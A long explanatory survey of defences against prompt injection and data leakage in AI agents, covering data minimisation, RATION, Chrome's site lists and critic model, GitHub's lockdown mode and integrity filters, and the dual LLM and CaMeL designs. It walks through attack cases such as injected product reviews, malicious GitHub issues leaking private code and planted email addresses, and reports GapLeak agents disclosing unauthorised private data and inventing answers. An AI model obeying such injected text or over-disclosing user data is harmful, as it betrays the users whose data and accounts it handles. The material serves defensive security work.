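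Those figures count every permission removed, including ones that the task needed. The classifier denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and those tasks would fail or require someone to grant access by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, made this mistake in 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, against 23% for the classifier in the same comparison. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that standard at its main setting. The classifier also treats the task description as trustworthy. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into it, the email could contain a request for access to the payroll database, which the classifier may grant.

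Minimisation can also apply to what an agent sees on a screen, which may include private notifications or login codes unrelated to its task. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on the user's device that scores each screen element for sensitivity and relevance to the task, then removes unnecessary private elements before the screen contents go to a remote model.

### When a new need appears midway

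Even a careful minimiser can't anticipate every legitimate question. For example, a doctor may ask about the patient's exercise habits when the user's request mentioned only a sore knee. AirGapAgent then asks the user, who can approve releasing that one field. The outsider's question still can't reach the minimiser, but it can reach the user, who may be persuaded by a plausible story just as a model may be.

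An agent that can look up missing information itself may do so without asking. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents a short summary containing nearly everything they needed to fill in a form. The summary lacked one required field, such as an insurance number, but the agents could open a folder or account containing the full records. The website requested the missing field and suggested that extra details would be helpful, but it contained no injected commands.

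Many agents searched the records for the field and then submitted other private information they had found there. The rate of unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent programs and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On the medical form, the missing field raised the share of sensitive records that GPT-5.4 opened from 16.7% to 58.3%. On a job application, three models invented an email address instead.

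Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation is necessary but not sufficient. Their results are perhaps better evidence that minimisation must be enforced, because the agents they tested could still reach everything the summary left out. AirGapAgent's conversing model has no access to the vault, so if it lacked information for a field, it could only leave the field blank, invent an answer or ask the user. Instructions were a poor substitute for that separation. When the researchers told the agents explicitly which sources and fields were allowed, the agents completed only 30% of tasks, and 77% of those still disclosed something unauthorised.

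A check just before the form was sent worked much better. It removed any field the task didn't permit, which eliminated more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites an agent's tool calls to reduce the private data in them. Checks on outgoing data are also useful after data has been legitimately released, because AirGapAgent controls which data enters the conversation but doesn't track it afterwards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that extending the protection to later steps means tracking the restrictions on each piece of data, which is what confidentiality labels are for.

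Commercial products mostly offer cruder controls. In an October 2026 audit of documentation for 30 AI products, Kochar and colleagues found that 21 of the 28 products where such settings made sense had settings to limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach. Only seven of the 30 offered a way to filter or mask sensitive data. Users of most of these products can disconnect a mailbox but can't easily release only the email a task requires.

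### Wrong actions and accumulated risk

Withholding data does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing the powers it needs for its task. An agent that knows only the user's name and phone number can still book a table for thirty people. An agent that pays the rent must be able to move money, and an injected instruction can make it change the payee without using any private data.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) address this side of the problem by limiting what the agent does over a whole task. The team, mostly from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, argues that checking actions one at a time misses harm that builds up. For example, an agent may be allowed to restart a service, but if an attacker tricks it into doing so repeatedly, the service will stay offline.

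Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as an approved email recipient or a maximum payment. It also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and separate thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change or execute something, and tokens used. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past runs stayed within.

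Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call crosses a threshold, the code only pauses it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by 50% to avoid constant interruptions. In one example, a customer's request for a quote contains an instruction to email the quote to an outside auditor. RATION blocks the email because the user had approved only one recipient.

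On AgentDojo, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 62.5% to 0.0%, while utility without attacks fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. On DTap, a newer benchmark whose attacks come from an automated attacker, the attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% and utility barely changed. Most of the reduction in attack success came from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, they alone cut the rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool lists lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%.

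Du and colleagues also tested attacks optimised against RATION, using DTap's telecommunications tasks. The strongest succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's ordinary attacks. Most of the successful attacks altered the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

These results depend on having records of similar tasks. In the main experiments, the records came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than a real user's next request would resemble their last. A request that matches no category gets access to every tool and the loosest thresholds. RATION also does little to limit the agent's access to private data. Its limits apply to tools, recipients, amounts and activity, so it would not catch a false project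 summary sent to the manager's approved address.

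## Restricting which sources an agent reads: Chrome and GitHub

An agent that needs both private data and the power to act is safer if fewer strangers can write text that it reads. Restricting its sources reduces its exposure to untrusted text, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. Google limits the agent in its Chrome browser to websites relevant to the task, and GitHub checks who wrote each piece of text.

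### Chrome's two lists of websites

Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, so a shop and a webmail service have different origins. The policy stops a script on the shop's page from reading the user's mail, even if the user is logged in to both. A browsing agent weakens this separation because it often has to read one site and type into another. An attacker who hijacks the agent could use it to copy data between any sites where the user is logged in.

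*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design meant to restore the separation. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of read-only origins and a list of read-writable origins. The agent can read pages from both lists, but it can act on (click or type in) only pages from read-writable origins.

Suppose a user is logged in to 30 sites, and a task requires the agent to read two of them and act on a third. A hijacked agent could still copy data from the first two sites into the third, but it could not access the other 27.

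The browser can enforce part of this by never sending the model content from other origins. Many pages embed frames from elsewhere, such as banner adverts, and the design hides a frame from the model if its origin is on neither list. This would stop an attacker from reaching the model by buying an advert on a reputable site.

### Who can add a site

The planner proposes new origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never receives web content, because an injection in that content could instruct it to admit the attacker's site. AirGapAgent's minimiser finishes before the conversation starts, but the gating function runs during the task, when the planner may already be following an injection.

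Users can also share open pages with the agent. The planner can use their content, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin. If a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin, Chrome checks that navigation too.

A web address can carry stolen data, so Chrome also has a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

According to the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser allows navigation within the same origin. It checks other navigations against fixed lists, including any set by an employer, and a block overrides a permission. If an address is on none of these lists, Chrome makes a further check, which may involve querying Google's server or asking the user.

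### A model that checks actions without reading pages

Even on a permitted site, a hijacked agent could do something the user never wanted. Google therefore added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that reviews each action after the planner chooses it. The critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page content, and checks only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker says the design draws partly on the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, two earlier proposals for keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

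Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic directly. A hostile page can still influence what the critic sees, because the planner reads the page before choosing the action. If the metadata includes text that the agent is about to type, for example, an attacker could try to use that text to give the critic instructions. Google has not published a full list of what the metadata contains.

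The critic can also make mistakes without an attacker's help. Code can reliably enforce the lists of sites, but the lists themselves can contain mistakes because a variant of the critic helps decide what goes on them by judging whether a new origin is relevant.

### A shopping task

In Google's example, a user asks the agent to put two white T-shirts from a particular shop in the cart. The gating function makes the shop read-writable, and the planner searches the shop and opens a product page. If nothing goes wrong, the planner proposes adding the shirts to the cart, the critic approves, and the user takes over to pay.

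Now suppose that one of the product reviews contains an injection, and that the planner follows it. What happens next depends on what the attacker wants:

| What the hijacked agent tries | How Chrome's design should respond |
|---|---|
| Open the user's webmail | The gating function refuses, because webmail has nothing to do with T-shirts |
| Open an invented web address containing private data | The fixed rule blocks the address |
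| Post the user's home address in a public review at the shop | The lists allow it because the shop is read-writable, so the critic has to reject it |
| Add a more expensive white T-shirt to the cart | The lists allow it, and the critic may approve because the action resembles the request |
| Pay for the order | The agent pauses and asks the user to approve or complete the payment |

The lists don't stop the planner from reading the review, because it comes from the same origin as the product description. Parker names user reviews as a source of injections, and many other useful sites, such as forums and social networks, consist largely of text written by strangers. Blocking these sites would make the agent much less useful, and hiding only the user-written parts of a page requires a finer filter than a list of origins.

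For text that gets through, Chrome also uses spotlighting and a classifier that checks each page for injections while the planner works.

As a last protection, Chrome asks the user to confirm some actions. It asks before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". A user who reaches the payment page may notice an unexpected price, but probably won't notice that the agent passed over a better shirt because of a fake review.

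### What Google has released and measured

Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. With a single list, the agent can presumably also type on sites it only needs to read. In the example of the user with 30 accounts, a hijacked agent could then copy data between any of the three permitted sites.

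Some of the checks can also be turned on or off. In one undated version of Chromium's code, general navigation gating and questions to the user about sensitive sites are on by default, while confirmation of moves to new origins is off. The code can also black out frames from other sites in screenshots, but only with a screenshot method that is off by default. Google can change such settings remotely, so the browser people use may behave differently.

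Google released the agent to the public as auto browse on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In May, Google (2026) announced an Android version and a planned connection to Gemini Spark, its always-on personal agent. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August, Berschadski (2026) again describes the critic and the limits on sites but does not say whether Google has added the separate read-only list.

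Google has built automated systems that generate malicious websites and attack the agent with them. Parker says the attack success rate guides engineering changes, but neither he nor Berschadski gives that rate or says how often the critic rejects a legitimate action or the gating function blocks a useful site. Chromium's code can record how often Google's server accepts or rejects a new origin, so the company may have some of this information. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through the agent's security boundaries, but the reward is little evidence of how common flaws are.

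### GitHub's lockdown mode

Restricting an agent to a list of websites would help little on GitHub, where employees and strangers write on the same pages. Anyone can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository (a project's collection of code). Developers often give agents access to issues through GitHub's connector, the GitHub MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

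Security company Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that a malicious issue could make an agent leak private data through the GitHub MCP connector. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers regarded this as a problem with the overall design and found no flaw in the connector's code. Developers could prevent the leak by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many would choose "always allow".

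In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through the remote version of the connector. If the scan finds a password or similar secret, it blocks the call unless the user chooses to proceed. This makes it harder to steal credentials, but the scan may find nothing to block in ordinary private code.

Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) introduced in December, filters what the agent reads. In a public repository, the connector passes on text only if its author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code. If the agent requests an issue or pull request by anyone else, the connector returns an error. If it requests comments or reviews, the connector returns only those by people with push access.

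The mode is optional and has no effect in private repositories. GitHub also introduced a milder protection, on by default, that removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks. An attacker therefore can't easily hide an instruction from human readers, but the protection doesn't remove visible instructions.

### Problems with checking an author's access

Lockdown mode needs a reliable way to find out who has push access. In April 2026, the developer kerobbi reported in *Fix lockdown mode permission check* that common types of access token could not list a repository's collaborators. GitHub returned an empty list without an error, so the connector treated every author as someone without push access and blocked everything.

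The proposed fix looked up each author's permission separately, and kerobbi expected this to work with any valid token. But in August, the IT company Classmethod got an error from the same kind of lookup. Its *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes how a tester tried to read two issues in a repository where they were not a collaborator. Lockdown mode refused both, although one issue's author probably had push access. The tester concluded that the mode suits people protecting their own repositories but not those reading someone else's.

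Both faults blocked too much text, which is the safer way for such a filter to fail. But a developer who can't read any issues may turn the mode off.

### A finer filter in GitHub's automated workflows

In 2026, GitHub applied a more detailed version of this idea to Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents on repository chores such as sorting issues and updating documentation. The product became generally available on October 28 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, explains the filter in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. Each item gets a trust level, and a gateway outside the model removes anything below the workflow's threshold.

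| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text by owners, members and collaborators; trusted bots; everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Text by people who have contributed code or are making their first contribution |
| `none` | Everything else, except text by blocked users |

The default threshold in public repositories is `approved`, according to GitHub's documentation. Private repositories have no automatic threshold. Maintainers, the people who run a repository, can let a stranger's issue through by adding a chosen label, or by giving it a thumbs-up if they have turned on another setting. They can also use labels to hide an item, and a refusal overrides an approval.

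The approval label lets the agent read a useful bug report without admitting everything else its author writes. But the maintainer then has to review the report for security, and someone who approves it because the bug looks real may not read every line of a long error log. The author may also be able to edit the issue after approval. GitHub's published rule depends on whether the label is present and doesn't mention changes to the text.

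### Useful reports from strangers

Filtering by author works poorly for agents whose job is to read what the public writes. GitHub says developers can safely turn off lockdown mode for issue sorting, planning and spam detection if the workflow has other suitable controls. GitHub's example agent for automated repository maintenance uses the `unapproved` threshold to see issues from contributors and first-time contributors. That threshold still excludes people who report a bug but have never submitted code.

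GitHub's automated *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) provides some evidence of the downside of filtering in its own Agentic Workflows project. In the week to April 1, the filter removed 439 items across 13 workflow runs, all on the last two days. Of these items, 430 were issues. Two agents for sorting issues accounted for 315 of the removals. They kept trying and failing to process reports from the community, then found the same reports again on the next scheduled run.

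The total therefore overstates how many separate reports the agents missed, and it doesn't show how many items, if any, contained an injection. Lowering the threshold by one level would probably not have helped much, since only 97 of the 439 removals carried the `unapproved` tag. The rest appear to have come from people with no record of contributing to the project.

GitHub's published figures show what the filter removed but include no attack success rate for lockdown mode or the newer filter. Such a rate would be simple to measure for a stranger's direct comment, which the filter should always remove. Testing attacks that reach the agent through people whose content the filter allows would be more informative.

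### When a trusted author passes on hostile text

Filtering by an author's standing relies on who posted the text, who may not be the person who wrote it. A maintainer might paste a customer's email or a stranger's error message into an issue, and GitHub would treat the whole post as the maintainer's. The April fix also added GitHub's automation account to lockdown mode's trusted bots, so a script that copied outside text into a comment could create the same problem. Private repositories can also contain text from outsiders, such as imported support requests, but the newer filter counts everything in them as approved.

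GitHub Next also acknowledges that malicious comments from a maintainer's compromised account would still count as approved. It relies on other protections, including a network firewall and restrictions on what the agent can write, to limit the damage.

The filter does not prevent a leak if an injection gets through. GitHub's system records which data came from private repositories, but GitHub Next says the system does not yet stop the agent from sending that data elsewhere. In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that a single public issue could make a workflow leak private code (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described the workflow as misconfigured.

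The released product's protections still depend on how it is configured. Agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission. For agents that must read everything, such as spam detectors, GitHub recommends the `none` threshold and a review before anyone applies the agent's output. Restricting such an agent to the one public repository it serves would also stop it from reading private code, though an injection could still make it label a serious bug as spam.

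## Removing text from the context: four design patterns

Some agents have to read what strangers write, so a filter on authors or websites can't protect them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) accepts that hostile text will reach a model and may take it over. Its guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

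The rule also covers what the agent writes. A reply can contain a link that carries private data to an attacker, or text that misleads another agent later, so removing dangerous tools is only the minimum. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post about the paper, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model does next, both its words and its tool calls.

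### Why the authors give up on general-purpose agents

Developers usually want an agent to handle any request, so they give it powerful tools such as the ability to run code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such an agent is unlikely to be reliably safe while it depends on today's kind of language model, even with better training and detectors. They compare the problem to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not stopped subtly altered pictures from fooling models.

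They therefore argue that the useful agents developers can secure now are those built for one application. If a chatbot only needs to file returns and look up orders, ordinary code can block every other action. They describe six patterns for building such agents. Two, dual LLM and code-then-execute, let a planner work with text it cannot read, and the other four are simpler.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and judge the utility and security of several designs for each, but they run no benchmark and report no attack success rates. Their claims about utility are estimates, though a reader can check most of the security claims by tracing where the data goes.

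A later proof supports a strict version of the guiding rule. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers a monitor that checks every tool call and, when the agent first reads untrusted text, permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The computer-checked proof shows that an attacker can then learn nothing beyond what they could learn from an agent that runs the same plan and never obeys injections.

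The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the moments when the model follows an injection are fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of permitted ones. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as deleting a file. The monitor must act no later than the first untrusted read, because an injection can take effect at any point after that.

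This version of the rule makes the agent much less useful. The mailbox agent could read the project emails but couldn't send the summary to the manager, because the monitor would have withdrawn the sending tool. The four simpler patterns are each meant to keep some of this usefulness.

### Action-selector: a chatbot with a fixed list of actions

In the action-selector pattern, the model never reads what an action returns. It only translates a request in ordinary language into one or more predefined actions, which the program carries out. In the paper's example, a customer-service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for changing a password or payment details. An action can also be a template with blanks, such as a database query where the model fills in a product name.

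If a stranger hides an instruction on the order page, it never reaches the model, because the chatbot passes on the link without opening it. An attacker can still try to influence the customer's message, for example by tricking the customer into pasting text into the chat. That text could make the model choose the wrong action, but only one on the list.

If the actions have blanks to fill in, the attacker could also get the chatbot to enter a wrong value, such as another customer's order number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest requiring customers to log in before the chatbot acts for them, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

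For a furniture shop's chatbot, the paper compares the action-selector pattern with a looser design in which a classifier accepts any message about furniture. An attacker can put a question about sofas and an unrelated demand in the same message, and the classifier has to accept or reject both together. The action-selector instead compares the message with a list of approved requests. An attacker may be able to manipulate the comparison, but every request on the list should be safe to carry out.

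The chatbot will refuse reasonable requests that its developers did not foresee. It also can't make a decision that depends on an action's result. It can handle "Cancel my order if it hasn't shipped" only if a developer has already written the status check into an action. It can't summarise an email or compare two web pages, because the model can't read them.

### Plan-then-execute: a schedule for the boss

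The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent read outside text, but only after it has decided what to do. A user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before opening the calendar, the model commits to two tool calls:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The program will run only these calls. The assistant fills the blank after reading the calendar. If a stranger's invitation contains an order to forward the user's mail, the model may try to obey, but the plan contains no call that forwards mail, and the address is already fixed.

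The attacker can still rewrite the whole body of the email. The boss could receive, from the user's real address, a false schedule or a request to approve a payment. The guiding rule therefore holds only in the narrow sense that the user triggered the email. If the boss also uses an agent, the body could contain an injection aimed at that agent.

AgentDojo's tool filter, an early form of this pattern, fixed only which tools the agent could use. Fixing the recipient's address as well prevents an agent that needs the email tool from emailing a stranger.

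Some plans can't specify that much in advance. For example, a user might ask the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a vacation. The assistant has to find the addresses in past emails and meetings, so the plan can't contain them, and an attacker may be able to influence who receives the message.

Replying to an attacker's email is more dangerous, because the attacker is then the correct recipient. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look for more private information and put it in the reply in invisible characters. Dongol proves that an injection can leak data without any extra tool call if it can overwrite a value that the plan later sends.

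The pattern also rules out tasks whose steps depend on data the agent reads while working. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) says that plans made in advance suit software engineering poorly, because an agent fixing a bug has to run the code, see what fails and change its approach.

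It is unclear how common such requests are. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other websites. They judged that a program written in advance could complete all of them. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a language model while it ran. For the other 19%, it would need one to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review was negative, but not to choose new actions.

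These judgements assume that every website offers a complete set of documented functions for programs to use, but those offered by WebArena's forum are enough for only 33% of its tasks. Benchmark requests also tend to spell out the whole task, as Wang and colleagues observed, so real users may ask for open-ended work more often.

Chow and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Piet's, built an agent that writes a complete program before contacting the website. They compared it with two agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last:

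| Agent | Utility | Attack success rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | 77.8% | 0.0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with website functions and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

The utility figures come from the 581 WebArena tasks that remained after Chow and colleagues removed vague requests and others they could not score. On these tasks, fixing the plan did not reduce utility, although it made the agent much slower. The researchers prepared the website functions by hand, but they gave the second agent the same functions, so these can't explain its lower score.

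The security test used 84 attacks that tried to make the agent do something outside its task. Chow and colleagues did not try to prevent attacks that change the outcome of a permitted step, such as tricking a shopping agent into buying a counterfeit. The 0.0% therefore does not measure whether an attacker could rewrite the email to the boss.

### Map-reduce: one model per invoice

The map-reduce pattern is named after a method for splitting a large computation among many machines. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to accounting. An ordinary agent might read every file into one context window, where instructions in a malicious file could lead it to collect other files and send them to an attacker.

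In the map step of map-reduce, the program starts a separate model for each file. Each model reads only its own file, has no tools that could do harm, and answers yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. In the reduce step, the agent gathers the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email.

A malicious file can make the model that reads it give the wrong answer, which causes the file to be sent to accounting. An attacker could get the same result with a convincing fake invoice. The malicious file cannot change the answer about any other file or choose a new recipient.

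This protection depends on what reaches the reduce step. That step can be ordinary code running a calculation that one tampered input can't distort much. If a model does it instead, the program must first check that each answer has the permitted form, such as a number. The model that writes the email must also attach the invoices without reading them, since reading them would expose it to any injection they contain. File names need the same care, because an attacker may have chosen them.

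It is less clear how much text an answer can safely contain. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. Willison wonders whether that is safe, because an attacker could stay within the limit and still hint at a command for deleting files by naming a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`. Hu and colleagues observe that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long, so a 30-character limit may work well in practice, but it does not give the same guarantee as a yes-or-no answer.

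The pattern suits questions that models can answer one item at a time. To compare toasters, for example, the program could have an isolated model read each customer review and record whether it mentions a good price or ease of use. The program would then add up the results. A fake review could praise its own product in every category, as fake reviews already do, but it couldn't order the assistant to recommend a different product.

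The assistant would also miss a serious fault that fits none of the categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose categories first, which helps only with faults the model can predict. Questions that require comparing documents are difficult too. No isolated model could determine whether two invoices charge for the same work, although the program might find duplicates if each model extracted a date and an amount.

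An assistant that finds and organises files on a computer gives the most direct comparison between these patterns, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider several designs for the same job:

| Design | What the user loses | What a malicious file can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of system commands | Nothing, though the model may delete files by mistake | Run any command |
| User approves every command | Time, and many users won't understand the commands | Disguise a harmful command as a harmless one |
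| Action-selector | Most of the ability to search by vague description | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | Tasks where one result determines the next command | Misuse the commands in the plan |
| Map-reduce | Tasks that the assistant can't split up file by file | Get itself moved or copied to the wrong place |

In the plan-then-execute design, the model might commit to using only `find` and `mv`, the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan doesn't specify which files to find or where to move them.

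### Context-minimisation: deleting the customer's prompt

Plan-then-execute and map-reduce assume the user's request is safe. A public chatbot can't make that assumption, because the customer may be the attacker, and even an honest customer may paste in text from a hostile website. Context-minimisation deals with this by removing the request from the context after the agent has used it.

In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The program runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the context window. The model then writes its reply from the results, without seeing the demand for a discount.

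Willison found this pattern slightly confusing at first. As he understands it, the protection works if the returned data cannot include any of the customer's original words. For instance, a search that repeated the customer's phrase above its results could reintroduce the injection.

The customer still controls the query and therefore which offers the model sees. If the database also contains prices meant only for staff, a manipulated query might retrieve them, so the database must enforce its own access rules.

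Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. Even if the chatbot shows only word-for-word extracts from the leaflet, a user could manipulate the search so that it leaves out a contraindication (a reason not to take the drug).

The reply also does not reflect anything in the customer's message that isn't in the query. A customer who asked for a simple explanation in Spanish might get a technical one in English. The agent can't answer "is this better than the quote I pasted above?" unless the query included the other quote.

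Deleting the original message may not be enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis to the patient. If the program deletes only the patient's message, an injection may survive in the summary. Deleting the summary too protects the explanation from that injection, but the explanation then can't respond to anything the patient said. Either way, the patient's message can still distort the summary, which may lead to a wrong diagnosis.

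They also suggest restricting the summary to fixed fields with no free text. They expect this to preserve most of the chatbot's usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. A patient with an unusual complaint might not be able to describe it in those fields.

The same care applies if an agent gets its tools back after deleting untrusted text. Dongol describes an agent that handles one email after another and regains its sending tool for each new request. The agent can leak data if the previous email is still in its context. A fresh session prevents this only if it clears everything the model retains from the email, including memory carried over between sessions.

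### An SQL agent that never sees its results

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' SQL agent shows how much capability an agent can lose when it can't read query results. The agent answers questions about a company's databases, such as "Show the distribution of salaries in department C". In the ordinary version, the model writes a database query, reads the result, and writes Python code to analyse or plot it. It can revise the query and the code until it decides it has enough to answer the question.

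Other people may be able to write to the database. A customer could type an instruction into an address field, for example, and the model would read it while it had access to the database and could run code. In the secure design, the model writes the query and the Python code that turns the results into an answer or a chart. No model reads the results, so an instruction in the address field cannot influence the model.

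But the agent can no longer judge whether the data answers the question. Suppose the database lists department C as "Customer Care". The query finds nothing, and the code draws an empty chart. An ordinary agent could notice this, look up the department names and try again, but this one can't tell that anything went wrong.

Errors that produce a plausible chart are worse. If some salaries in the table are monthly and others annual, the user may believe a chart that mixes them. The agent can still write a single query and analyse or plot the result, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard as its basic use. They suggest asking the user for feedback on the quality of the answer. An analyst who knows the data may spot the mistake, but the agent is also meant for people who can't write SQL, who are less likely to notice.

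Some feedback can safely return to the planning model. When a program written by Chow and colleagues' web agent fails, the model receives a restricted error message, such as a notice of an invalid filter name, and can rewrite the program up to three times. These messages must never contain text from the website's content. The program can also report how many results it found without revealing them. An SQL agent with a similar channel could learn that its query returned no rows, but not that the salaries were in different units.

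Hiding the results also doesn't protect against a malicious question, which could get the model to write harmful Python code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox can stop the code from damaging other systems, but the answer or chart can still reveal data that the person asking shouldn't see. To prevent that, the database has to restrict what each user's queries can retrieve.

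## Planning without reading: the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL

The secure SQL agent can't detect a failed query because no model reads the query's results. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between a planner, which has tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools, stores their results in variables, and passes only the variables' names to the planner.

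Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat map-reduce as a special case of this pattern. In the full pattern, the quarantined model can return any text, not just a yes or a number, because the planner handles the text without reading it.

### One email address, from message to tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send an agenda to the address that Julia gives in her latest email. The planner and the controller would divide the work like this:

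| What the planner writes | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Fetch Julia's latest email and call it `$VAR1` | Fetches the email and stores its text |
| Ask the quarantined model for the address in `$VAR1` and call it `$VAR2` | Puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer, `julia@example.org` |
| Send the agenda to `$VAR2` | Replaces `$VAR2` with the stored address and sends the email |

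After each step, the controller sends the planner only a notice that the step has finished. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. It could repeat the instruction in its answer, but the planner never reads that answer.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

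He called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single new feature that lets untrusted text through to the planner would undo the protection. The user can also still be tricked, because the controller displays text that the quarantined model wrote. That text could contain private data disguised as gibberish and ask the user to paste it into an attacker's website, promising a funny picture in return.

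### CaMeL: a program with rules about where data may go

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out another weakness. The planner decides to send an email, but the quarantined model supplies the address. If Julia's email comes from an attacker, or an attacker can edit the file that contains her address, the assistant may send the agenda to the wrong person without making any unplanned tool calls. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, said this flaw was new to him and welcomed the researchers' remedy.

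CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") uses the code-then-execute pattern. The planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program before any model reads outside data. The program can contain loops and conditions, which makes it more flexible than the fixed list of calls in plan-then-execute. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new branch.

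In the researchers' example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. A simplified program would be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
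send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes a program in a restricted version of Python, and CaMeL's own interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources.

Suppose an outsider with access to the notes has added a line giving Bob's new address as `bob@attacker.example`. The first line of the program loads the notes, and the interpreter labels them as untrusted. The quarantined model then returns the attacker's address from the added line. A format check doesn't catch this because the address is a valid email address, but the interpreter records that it came from the notes.

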